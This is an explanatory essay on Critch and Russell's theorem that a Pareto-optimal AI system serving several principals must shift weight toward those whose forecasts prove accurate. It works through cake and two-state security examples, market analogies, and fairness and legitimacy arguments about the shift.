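# Legitimacy problems when an AI's deference to stakeholders decays after mistaken forecasts

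## How one AI system can serve several groups that disagree

Several people, companies or states can share one AI system that acts for all of them. If they disagree about how the world works as well as about what they want, someone must decide how much the system will favour each of them and whether experience may change that. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied arrangements in which no party could expect to do better without another expecting to do worse, each judging in advance by its own beliefs. They proved that under any such arrangement the system must give increasing priority to the parties whose predictions come true. The other parties lose influence, which raises the questions of whether they have a fair complaint and whether they will stay.

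Critch and Russell's problem is theoretical and concerns an idealised agent rather than a product in use. They suggest that people might one day share an office assistant for a team, robots for a household or a security system for several nations, but they warn that making any of these viable may be a significant technical challenge.

### Two states and one security system

In the security system example, which uses invented figures, a coastal state and an inland state jointly own an AI system that defends their computer networks. Each month the system has some spare capacity, which it can use for the coastal state's networks, use for the inland state's, or split equally between them. Each state scores a month at 10 if its networks get all the spare capacity, 6 if they get half, and 0 if they get none.

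The two states also disagree about what the enemy will attack. The coastal state thinks each month's main attack has a three-in-four chance of hitting a port and a one-in-four chance of hitting a power grid. The inland state thinks the odds are the other way round.

Suppose the system starts by giving each state a weight of one half. Splitting the capacity evenly then has a weighted score of 6, and giving it all to one state has a score of 5, so the system splits it. Then the first attack hits a power grid. Under the rule that Critch and Russell derived, the system multiplies each state's weight by the probability that state had assigned to this outcome, which is a quarter for the coastal state and three quarters for the inland one. The ratio of their weights is now 1 to 3. An even split still scores 6, but giving everything to the inland state scores 7.5, so the coastal state gets nothing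 the next month. If the second and third attacks also hit power grids, the ratio becomes 1 to 9 and then 1 to 27.

The coastal state agreed to this arrangement because, before the first attack, it saw a three-in-four chance that the system would soon work for it alone. It therefore expected a value of 7.5 from the following month, compared with 6 from a permanent even split. The inland state made the same calculation from the opposite forecast. Three months later, the coastal state cares about its networks as much as it did before, but the system gives them almost no weight.

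### Weights, beliefs and interests

Critch and Russell call each party the system acts for a *principal*. Each principal has a *world-model*, which is its beliefs about how the world works, stated as probabilities of what the system will observe. Its *prior* is the world-model it holds when the system is set up. Each principal also has a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the principal values it, like the 10, 6 and 0 above.

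Their proof assumes that the principals know one another's priors and still do not want to change their own. Their paper describes this assumption as critical, and it is a strong one for two governments that keep secrets from each other.

A principal's *weight* is the number that sets how much its interests count in the system's choices. Its *influence* is its actual effect on what the system does, which may not be proportional to its weight. After the first attack, the coastal state's weight fell from a half to a quarter, but its share of the spare capacity fell from a half to nothing. Weight matters when principals' interests conflict, but when they don't, even a small weight can be enough. If the inland state does not care when the system runs maintenance on the ports, the coastal state's wishes determine the time even at a weight of 1 in 28.

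An arrangement is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can improve it for one principal without making another worse off. Whether an arrangement qualifies depends on when preferences are judged. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that economists can judge preferences *ex ante*, before the uncertainty is resolved, or *ex post*, afterward. The two states chose a policy that was Pareto optimal ex ante, with each state judging by its own forecast.

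### Harsanyi's theorem

With shared beliefs none of this shifting would happen. The economist John Harsanyi proved the basic result in 1955, and Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a clean modern version. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, so that everyone works from the same probabilities. Suppose every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does whoever decides for the group. Suppose also that the decider respects unanimity: if everybody finds one lottery at least as good as another, the decider agrees, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, so does the decider. Then the decider must be ranking lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

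W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive numbers and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. For a shared AI system this means that, when the principals hold the same beliefs, an efficient policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities from start to finish. Critch and Russell recover this as a special case of their own theorem. Principals with the same beliefs always give the same probability to what the system observes, so no observation can move one weight relative to another.

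Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Karni and Weymark describe the ratio of two people's weights as a rate of exchange between their utilities, which depends on the scale chosen for each person. To get equal weights, they have to rescale everyone's utility to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and require the decider to be indifferent when two people want opposite things equally strongly and everyone else is indifferent. They acknowledge that this is a normative judgement. The states would therefore have to negotiate equal weighting, because it does not follow from the theorem. A change in the weights is easier to interpret than their level, since rescaling a utility function alters the ratio by the same factor at every date, so a change from 1:1 to 1:27 is a twenty-sevenfold loss of relative weight on any scale.

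The theorem fails when people assign different probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain why for two people who rank at least one pair of options the same way. If the two differ only in what they value, a weighted sum of utilities still works. If they differ only in what they believe, the decider can average their probabilities. If they differ in both, no decider with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can respect every preference they share. Critch and Russell's solution gives up fixed weights but still respects every shared preference, including those people hold for incompatible reasons.

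### Why share a system at all

Two states that disagree this much could each build their own system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, argue that this is the outcome to worry about. Rivals that find it hard to share control of one powerful system are each under some pressure to race, so that they have a say in how the technology is first used. Racing teams take safety risks they would otherwise avoid. A system built to account for the beliefs and values of several users would relieve some of that pressure. Critch and Russell had made the same case for two nations, "allies or adversaries", and preventing such an arms race was Critch's main reason for working on the theorem.

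Critch and Krueger also expect demand for shared control to arise whether or not anyone plans for it. Outsiders will want a say in any highly capable system. The builders may disagree with each other too, because people who never expected to succeed may not have discussed what to do if they did. Sharing control could also improve safety, because a group may be willing to expose the public to some danger to advance its own political agenda, and a partner who shares the danger but not the agenda has a reason to object.

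The argument for joint control rests on incentives and has no measurements behind it, and Critch and Krueger say only that sharing can relieve the pressure "somewhat". They warn that the partners may come to depend on each other so heavily that one's failure brings down the other, or may collude against everyone else. The argument also assumes that each party prefers its share of the joint system to a system of its own, which depends partly on the weight each party gets. Critch and Krueger imagine two rival teams who, with a trusted mediator, agree on which of them would probably win a race, and then merge on terms that give the likely winner slightly more influence. Starting weights agreed this way reflect bargaining power, and the parties would set them before the first forecast is tested.

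### What a group can lose

When people say that a group has "lost influence" over a shared system, they may mean that the system no longer relies on the group's beliefs, that it gives less weight to the group's interests, or that the group no longer holds some right over the system. Much of the dispute about Critch and Russell's result comes from confusing these three meanings.

A group loses weight in the mildest way when the AI relies less on its beliefs. The security system might pool both states' forecasts to predict the next attack. After the coastal state's forecasts miss three times, the system would rely on them less, as anyone would with a poor weather forecaster, but would protect that state's networks as much as before. If both states valued the same outcomes, this would be the only kind of weight at stake.

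Critch and Russell's rule responds to a player's poor predictions by giving less weight to that player's interests. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, states both halves of the rule together. The machine uses each player's own beliefs to judge how well an action will serve that player, and it shifts priority between the players according to how well those beliefs predict what it observes. So if the coastal state has a bad record, the system still uses the coastal state's world-model, updated on the evidence, to work out what would be good for the coastal state, but gives that good less weight when choosing what to do.

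Stakeholders might also hold rights, such as a veto over certain actions or the power to shut the system down. Critch and Krueger discuss these powers separately from the weighing of beliefs and preferences, as a fallback for when ordinary instructions stop working. They suggest that some systems should shut down only if every overseer agrees, and others whenever any single overseer demands it. The simplest form of shared control is a computer that will not run a program until several people have typed in their passwords. Overseers who distrust one another may stop the system so often that it is not worth sharing, and once a society depends on the system, an overseer can coerce others by threatening to switch it off. For that reason, Critch and Krueger would give shutdown powers only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would probably make them revocable.

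The theorem does not cover rights. In Critch and Russell's model, the principals choose a policy at the start and then have no further part in running the system. Critch and Russell leave the case of principals with continuing control to future work. A coastal state whose weight has fallen to 1 part in 28 might therefore still hold a shutdown key, and by threatening to use it might regain more influence than it lost. A state could also keep half of the weight and have no means of stopping anything.

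The coastal state's repeated mistakes are a good reason to discount its forecasts, but a much weaker reason to stop defending its ports. A critic who compares reducing the state's weight to taking away someone's vote assumes that the state had a right to that weight. Whether it did depends on how the states drew up the agreement.

### Having the right to decide, and being accepted

Whether the system may keep deciding for the coastal state is a question of legitimacy, a word with two established meanings. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* calls an institution legitimate in the *normative* sense if it has the right to rule, and in the *sociological* sense if people widely believe that it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane note that disputes over the World Trade Organization's legitimacy are typically about the right itself, not about what people believe.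 The sociological sense descends from Max Weber. Philosophers who use the normative sense disagree about whether coercive power or authority is what needs justifying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. A shared AI system can raise the problem without coercing anyone, because it decides on behalf of a party that may no longer want it to.

Public belief that an authority is legitimate doesn't reliably show that it has the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a study of automated systems that make decisions about people, note that the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. They also insist that legitimacy is separate from accuracy and expertise. An excellent investment record would not entitle you to run the finances of a friend who wastes money. This counts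 against the view that the inland state's forecasting record is enough by itself to justify its larger share. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the coastal state signed an agreement and the friend never agreed to anything. A defender of the shift will rely on that signature more than on the forecasting record.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that most institutions cannot function well without acceptance, because people who see power over them as illegitimate find ways to resist, notably through the law. Their argument is about firms and public bodies. A state can resist more strongly than a job applicant can, by withholding its data or by leaving and building its own system.

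The two senses of legitimacy thus raise two questions about the shift in weights. The fairness question is whether a principal that has lost influence has a good complaint, given what it agreed to and how it forecast. The stability question is whether it will stay, given what it now thinks of the arrangement and what it could get by leaving, its *outside option*. A coastal state with no hope of building its own system may stay for decades in an arrangement it considers unjust. Another state might accept that it lost its bets fairly but still leave, because what the arrangement still offers it is worth less than going alone. Critch and Russell briefly acknowledged the stability problem when they wrote that contracts that settle bets could make negotiations more successful, provided that the principals "remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets were settled.

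## Why influence shifts toward the better predictor, and how fast

### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell use a cake to explain why two parties would agree to this. Alice and Bob own a robot that can cut the cake in half or give all of it to either one. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but they disagree about its colour. Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, and Bob thinks the reverse.

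Alice and Bob could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice thinks the cake is red with probability 0.9 and values a whole cake at 30, so this instruction is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 to her. Bob gets the same figure from his own probabilities. Both therefore prefer the second instruction, even though one of them will get nothing. It amounts to a bet on the colour, which the robot settles when it sees the cake. *Bet-settling* is the general name for this shift of weight toward principals whose beliefs predicted better.

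Alice and Bob bet only because they disagree so strongly. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, so each of them has to be more than two-thirds sure of a colour for the bet to be better than sharing. If they were each 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, less than the 20 they would get from half the cake.

The table gives the value of several possible instructions, with Alice and Bob each judging by their own beliefs.

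| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |

Always sharing is the only instruction here that is not Pareto optimal, because the bet is better for both of them.

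### Why fixed weights cannot produce the bet

Now suppose the robot gives Alice's interests a fixed weight r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r, looks at the cake, and picks the division with the highest weighted score. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, sharing scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). None of these scores depends on the cake's colour. If r is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake and Alice expects 0. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, they share and expect 20 each. If r is above 2/3, Alice gets the whole cake.

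The only remaining possibility is a tie. At exactly r = 1/3, sharing scores the same as giving everything to Bob, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But even if it shared every time, Alice would get only 20, which is less than 27. The same is true for Bob at r = 2/3. Critch and Russell conclude that no fixed weights can give both of them 27.

The robot can carry out the bet if it updates the weights by the same rule as the security system. If the weights start equal, a red cake shifts them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. The robot will carry out the same bet if Alice starts with anything from 2/11 to 9/11 of the weight, so bargaining for a larger starting weight within that range would gain her nothing.

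### The proof, step by step

Critch and Russell's *Pareto-optimal control theorem* covers any number of principals and any finite series of decisions. Its proof uses only basic facts about convex shapes and probability. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch called it "just linear algebra" and said it was special only in that someone had bothered to think about it.

The proof starts by drawing every possible policy as a point on a graph, with its value to Alice (by her beliefs) on one axis and its value to Bob (by his) on the other. The robot can also choose at random between two policies before it begins. A random mixture of this kind lies on the straight line between the two original points, so the set of all the points is convex, meaning that it has no dents. On the outer edge of a convex shape, every point is the furthest one in some direction. It follows that every Pareto-optimal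 policy maximises a sum

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. Here U₁ is Alice's utility and E₁ is an expectation calculated from Alice's beliefs, and U₂ and E₂ are the same for Bob. The sum looks like Harsanyi's, except that its two expectations use different probabilities.

Critch and Russell turn this into an imaginary problem with a single owner. A coin lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's side with probability w₂. The world then works as that person believes, and the robot's goal is to maximise that person's utility, but nobody tells the robot how the coin landed. The robot's expected score in this problem equals the sum above, so a policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is the best policy for the imaginary problem.

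The last step is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A robot that doesn't know how the coin landed can learn about it from what it observes. If it sees something that Alice thought likely and Bob thought unlikely, the coin probably landed on Alice's side. By Bayes' rule, the probability of her side is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the probability she gave to the observations. In the real problem, this means that

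a principal's current weight ∝ its starting weight × the probability its prior gave to what the system has observed,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". At each step the system multiplies each principal's expected utility by that principal's current weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. The probability in the rule is for the observations given the system's own actions. Principals get credit for predicting how the world responds, and none for guessing what the system will do.

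Alice and Bob fix the starting weights in the sum once, for policies as a whole. But the weight the system uses for its next decision changes after it has ruled out some of the futures that each principal thought possible.

Because the system still judges each principal's payoff by that principal's own beliefs, it can serve a losing principal badly even where that principal gets its way. Suppose the two states' security system has an idle hour each month that only the coastal state cares about. The system will use the hour to protect the coastal state's ports rather than its power grid, even after a long run of attacks on grids, because the coastal state still expects attacks on ports. An observer who trusted the inland state's forecasts would say that the coastal state gets less protection and gets it in the wrong place.

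The imaginary coin can also mislead, because it ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose utility the system ought to pursue. Critch says this link is a fiction. When Bob's weight rises, the system has not learned that Bob's interests matter more. Critch speculates that people who think roughly this way might feel they were answering a moral question by observing the world, when in fact they were shifting between outlooks that each combine a set of beliefs with a set of values.

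Critch doesn't recommend the rule. He told Filan that he expects many bad outcomes from the dynamics the theorem describes, and that he regards the theorem as "simultaneously a negative result". He cares about Pareto optimality because it makes a deal more likely. Neither party knows exactly how good the other's outside option is. If a plan could be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, the first party may needlessly reject it. This explains why negotiators would find the bet attractive, but not whether the result is fair to whoever loses.

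### How fast the weights move

Suppose the system observes a series of separate events, each with a 60% chance of happening. One group forecasts 60% every time and another forecasts 50%. When an event happens, the ratio of the 60% group's weight to the 50% group's weight goes up by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it doesn't happen, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The natural logarithm of the ratio, known as the log-odds, turns these multiplications into additions. On average, each event adds

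0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020.

These small steps add up. If the groups start with equal weights, the log-odds typically reach about 2.0 after 100 events. That is a ratio of 7.5 to 1, which leaves the 50% group with about 12% of the weight. After 300 events, the ratio is about 420 to 1 and the 50% group has roughly 0.2% of the weight.

In general, the average movement in the log-odds is the difference between the two groups' distances from the truth, measured by relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler distance. If the true probabilities of the possible outcomes are p and a group's forecasts are q, the group's distance is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the outcomes. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, use this measure to work out which traders survive in a market. The next table keeps the true chance at 60% and compares a perfectly accurate group with rivals who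 make different mistakes.

| Rival's forecast | Average movement per event | Rival's typical weight after 100 events | Events until the rival has 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 38% | about 900 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 12% | about 230 |
| 40% | 0.081 | 0.03% | about 57 |
| 20% | 0.382 | practically none | about 12 |

Doubling the error from 5 points to 10, or from 10 to 20, makes the weights move about four times as fast. A group can therefore keep its influence for a long time if its errors are small, but loses it almost immediately if they are large. These are typical paths, and the better forecaster can stay behind for quite a while by chance.

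The time this takes depends on how quickly the system accumulates separate observations. A security system that logged 300 separate events a day could use up a group's weight in a day. The events can be as unimportant as the colour of the cake, but they must be separate. If both states think that 300 probes come from a single attacker, and after the first probe they make the same predictions about the rest, only the first changes their weights.

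How quickly a group loses influence also depends on its utility function. Suppose the robot divides a new cake after every event and both groups value cake as Alice and Bob do. The 50% group would stop getting any cake once its weight fell below a third, which typically takes about 35 events. If each group's utility were instead the logarithm of its share, the weights would follow the same path, but the best division would always match them, and the group would still get 12% of each cake after 100 events.

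### When every group is wrong

The theorem compares the principals' priors only with one another, so a group can gain weight while forecasting badly, as long as the others do worse. The worse forecaster is the one with the larger relative entropy, even if its forecast is closer in percentage points. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, one group says 1% and the other says 25%. The 1% group is closer, but the natural log of its weight relative to the other group's falls by an average of 0.072 per event, because it drops sharply each time the event happens.

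If two groups are wrong in opposite directions, shifting influence toward the better predictor can make the combined forecast less accurate. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and one group says 80% while the other says 40%. The average of their forecasts is exactly right. But the 40% group is slightly less wrong by relative entropy, so in the long run it gets all the weight. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about markets, where selecting the most accurate trader removes the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases.

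Influence can also swing between two groups that are equally wrong. If attacks in the security example hit ports and grids equally often, the coastal state's forecast of 75% for ports and the inland state's forecast of 25% are equally bad, and the log-odds don't tend in either direction. But each attack still triples one state's weight relative to the other's. The system splits its spare capacity only when the numbers of port and grid attacks are exactly equal, and after 100 attacks there is only about an 8% chance of that. On average one kind of attack is ahead by about eight, which gives a ratio of more than 6,000 to 1. So one state will almost always get all the spare capacity, although neither is the better forecaster. Blume and Easley show that traders in this position keep swinging between holding nearly everything and holding almost nothing, however long they trade.

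### Probability zero

If a principal gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the rule multiplies that principal's weight by zero, and the weight stays at zero because every later update is also a multiplication. A principal that gave the event even a small probability would lose a lot of weight but could recover. If every principal had ruled out what the system then observed, all the terms in the sum would be zero, so every action would tie and the theorem would put no limit on what the system did next.

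Desai, Critch and Russell observed this in a simulation in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They built a simple agent that follows the rule and ran it in a version of FrozenLake, a test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. They put two goals on the grid. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 0.2 probability of leaving the agent on a neighbouring square it hadn't aimed for.

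In the first run the ice was not slippery. The agent set off toward goal 2, in the top right corner. Principal 1 was certain that each move would be clean, while principal 2 gave it a probability of 0.8, so each clean move multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1.25. By frame 9 the agent had made eight clean moves, which raised the ratio about sixfold. It then turned downward and went to goal 1. Desai and colleagues also ran the same policy on slippery ice. The agent slipped on its first move, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

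They also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects along the way, because a party that expects little from the system might be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point on the two paths, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world as the losing principal believed it to be, and averaged the reward. On the ice that never slipped, principal 2 expected a good chance of success until frame 9, when its estimate dropped sharply. On the slippery ice, principal 1 knew after one move that the agent would never reach its goal.

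Principal 2's weight had been falling with every move, but its expectations held up until the agent turned, probably because it expected a slip at any moment that would have wiped out its rival's weight. A losing principal may therefore notice its position late, since it judges its prospects by the same beliefs that are reducing its weight. Each path is a single run on a small grid, and the principals are just numbers in a program, so the results confirm that the rule works as the theorem predicts but don't show how people would react.

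### The same pattern in markets

Economists had already found that wealth can move between traders in this way, most simply in a betting market. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied bettors who always stake the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, known as Kelly betting. They proved that the market price is then the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. When an event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave it and divided by the price. If two bettors have equal wealth and forecasts of 60% and 50%, the price is 55%. If the event happens, the first bettor's share of the wealth rises to 54.5% and the second's falls to 45.5%. The ratio between their shares rises from 1 to 1.2, the same step as in the AI system's weights.

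Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and held random, fixed beliefs about an event that had a 50% chance of happening each round. In one run it happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest bettors were those who believed its chance was about two thirds. When bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, their wealth was still spread much more evenly after 150 rounds. The paper shows that betting a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to moving your belief part of the way toward the market's. By analogy, a principal that moved its prior toward its partner's before signing would lose weight more slowly if it turned out to be wrong and gain weight more slowly if it turned out to be right.

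Few real investors follow the Kelly rule, but the pattern can hold without it. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) proved that among traders who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved that under any Pareto-optimal division of consumption over time, whether or not a market produces it, only a person's beliefs and patience determine whether they keep a share in the long run.

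Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* why people would agree to this. Over a long enough series of events, someone who believes the chance of each is 60% is practically certain that about 60% of them will happen, while someone who believes it is 50% is just as certain that about half will. Each will gladly trade everything they would have in the future they consider impossible for more in the one they expect. Only one of those futures can happen, and whoever expected the other has already traded away everything they would have had.

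The mathematics of dividing goods starts with the same weighted sum that Critch and Russell use, in which each person's expectation is based on their own beliefs. Critch and Russell extended it to any series of actions, including actions whose effects the principals disagree about. Treating the shift as a quirk of AI would therefore be misleading.

 

But patience can outweigh accuracy. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's long-run survival depends on the logarithm of their discount factor (how much they value next period compared with this one) minus the relative entropy of their beliefs. In the earlier case of a 60% chance, suppose the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the trader who says 50% has one of 0.98. The second trader gains about 0.031 per period from patience but loses only 0.020 from bad forecasts, and so ends up with everything. The same could happen in a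 shared AI system if one principal cared much more than the other about the distant future.

The market results also have limits that apply to shared systems. Blume and Easley show that the results can fail when markets are incomplete, so that traders cannot bet on every possible outcome. In one of their examples, over-optimistic traders push up the price of an asset, and the rational traders respond by saving less and consuming more, and eventually disappear. A shared system whose owners restrict the bets it can settle might likewise fail to favour the better predictor. Borovicka shows that the survival results can also break down for people whose attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to shift consumption over time. Critch and Russell's theorem does not cover such principals, because it assumes that each principal ranks policies by expected utility.

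The traders in these models have one protection that Alice and Bob lack. Blume and Easley assume that consumption becomes enormously valuable to a trader who has almost none, so a losing trader's share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Alice gets no cake once her weight falls below a third.

### What the theorem assumes

The principals must have common knowledge of one another's priors, meaning that each knows the other's prior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Critch has since cast doubt on this kind of assumption while discussing a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which says that people cannot knowingly disagree if they started from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. Critch told Filan that both conditions are far from true of real people. His own theorem drops the shared prior but still requires common knowledge. In his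 experience, people who keep talking about a lasting disagreement always uncover some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. If he is right, two states might sign an agreement without realising that they mean different things by "an attack on a port", and the system would then settle a bet that neither of them intended to make.

Differences in information cause a related problem. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should move her beliefs toward his before she bets against him, and Critch suggests she might give up some weight in return for the evidence. He also warns that principals may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, utilities or fallback options. The model treats principals as ideal reasoners who change their beliefs only when they observe something new, but people often change their minds just by thinking. Critch described this to Filan as a major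 shortcoming of the framework.

The principals' lack of control once the system is running matters most for the one who loses influence, because a Pareto-optimal policy stays Pareto optimal as the weights shift. The principals will never both gain by reopening the agreement, so the loser can improve its position only at the winner's expense.

Finally, both sides have to keep their word. Alice's 27 depends on Bob letting the robot hand her a red cake. Suppose whoever loses the bet accepts the result with probability q and otherwise forces an even split. The bet is then worth 20 + 7q to each of them beforehand. That is 27 if the loser is certain to accept, 23.5 if there is an even chance, and 20, the same as sharing the cake from the start, if the loser always insists on half.

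## The case that the shift is fair because every group agreed to it

The most direct defence of the shift is that the losers agreed to it. Alice knew the terms and wanted them, and she would have kept the whole cake if it had been red, so she is going back on a deal if she now insists on half. The coastal state is in the same position. It knew that attacks on power grids would cut its weight, and it signed because it thought the enemy would mostly attack ports.

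### What the groups agreed to

Each state expected to be 1.5 worse off in the second month if it turned the bet down. Both signed voluntarily, and neither envied the other's side of the bet. By its own forecast, the coastal state would have valued the inland state's position at only 2.5. If a regulator had banned the bet to protect the eventual loser, both states would have had a complaint on the day of the ban, whereas the bet leaves at most one of them with a complaint, and only later.

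Outsiders may gain too, because a more attractive deal makes groups more likely to share ownership of an AI and less likely to race each other. Critch told Filan that he feared wars between countries over AI and "standards wars" between companies, which cause chaos even when nobody is hurt.

The theorem alone doesn't establish all of this, because giving Alice the whole cake whatever its colour is also Pareto optimal, even though Bob gets nothing. The defence therefore rests on the agreement rather than efficiency, and it works only if the starting weights gave each group more than it could have got by refusing.

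The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* raises a different doubt. Small changes in weight often make no difference to what the system does, but a change at a tipping point can make a large one. The post argues that a selfish principal would care only about tipping points, so principals who follow the rule must be betting for the common good. In the cake example, however, the rule and self-interest agree exactly. With equal starting weights, the robot switches from betting to sharing once half a cake is worth more than 27, which is also when Alice and Bob would stop wanting the bet.

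### Option luck and brute luck

Philosophers who ask whether people should bear the loss when a gamble goes badly often use the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck, which Butt (2012) discusses in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*. *Option luck* is how deliberate gambles turn out, when someone accepts an isolated risk that they "should have anticipated and might have declined", such as losing at roulette. *Brute luck* is how risks turn out when nobody takes them on in this way, such as the risk of lightning striking a house. Dworkin held that equality does not require the state to reverse inequalities that come from option luck.

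According to lecture notes from Pomona College, insurance can turn brute luck into option luck, because someone who could have insured against a loss and didn't has taken a gamble. Alice's loss is option luck because she could have insured herself completely by insisting on an even split, which would have meant giving up 7. She had also anticipated the risk, since she gave a green cake a 10% chance.

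The coastal state's loss is harder to classify. It chose to stake its influence on a world-model that it may not have chosen. Critch told Filan that people's priors mostly date from before they had met many other people, and that these priors differ with genes, culture and education. A group might forecast badly because its schools were poor or because an earlier government hid the facts. Holding the bad world-model would then be brute luck, while betting on it would still be option luck. A defender can reply that the group knew its partner disagreed and could have taken this as a warning. I think that reply is right about the bet, but it doesn't address the unequal starting points.

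The classification also depends on two background conditions. The first is that the gamble starts from a just position, as Dworkin's view assumes, but the two states may have set their starting weights by bargaining power. The second is that declining was a real option. If the inland state would have left to build its own system unless it got the bet, the coastal state was choosing between the bet and an arms race. A more dangerous race would strengthen the public case for the deal but also weaken the claim that anyone was free to refuse it.

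Dworkin's reason for letting gambles stand doesn't apply well here either. *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (Fleurbaey, 2007) quotes Dworkin's argument that if winners had to share with losers, nobody would gamble, and people who prefer a risky life could not have one. But Alice and Bob have no taste for risk, and each accepts the bet only because they expect to win it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that consent makes a gamble's outcome fair, even in ideal conditions. In an example that Butt examines, two people who are alike in every respect that matters to justice each have $100,000. Each stakes half of it on a coin toss, so one ends up with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. Cohen called this outcome "legitimate" in the sense that the loser has no just grievance, which is narrower than having the right to decide for others. But Cohen thought the outcome unfair,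 because nothing about the two people justifies the gap. Williams (2013) replies in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice* that choice can sometimes make an inequality just, not merely legitimate.

Butt argues that Cohen generalised too far from a coin toss. Butt's principle allows an inequality to be fair if it results from a morally relevant difference between people. A coin toss involves no such difference, but a bet that depends on judgement might. This helps a defender of the shift if the inland state is the better forecaster, but not if the states forecast equally badly and chance decides which of them gets the spare capacity. The principle also doesn't require the inequality to be proportional to the difference. The defender needs this, because a small but steady error can eventually take away almost all of a group's weight.

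These examples are about money, but weight in a shared system determines whose interests count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* mentions a recent criticism that theories of justice focus too much on compensating for bad luck and neglect equal dignity and standing. Someone who holds that view could accept Cohen's coin toss and still object to a bet that leaves one party with almost no say.

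### Critch's own assessment

Critch does not use the consent argument to defend his result. He told Filan that he treats Harsanyi's theorem and his own as descriptions, not advice. In his view, the theorem shows a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Making a deal as attractive as possible in advance persuades more people to join, but it rewards those with accurate beliefs and is unfair to those who misunderstood what would happen. Fixed weights give up some cooperation, and Critch thought even they would need an added fairness constraint. He did not know the right balance.

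Critch illustrated the problem with the interview itself, which he and Filan were recording with podcast software called Zencastr. Critch knew little about the company and assumed it was reasonably careful with data, as most software companies are. He asked Filan to imagine knowing that Zencastr was terrible about privacy. Critch would agree to the interview and find out later that someone had downloaded the recording and recovered his neighbour's conversations from faint traces of sound. Filan would have got his interview, and Critch would have been worse off because of his mistake. But Critch agreed because of that mistake, and might have refused if he had known. A shared AI system would settle a small bet like this at every step.

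When Filan asked how the research could make the world worse, Critch imagined someone simply running the formula. People would sign up "unwittingly" to a protocol that excited all of them at the start, and those with wrong beliefs would suffer badly. He thought this was unlikely, but possibly the most likely way for the idea to do great harm. He also hoped that nobody would lock in a future that left huge numbers of people without a say. Critch and Russell had suggested making a contract's bets explicit so that it would appeal more to both sides. This would also answer the complaint that people did not know they were betting.

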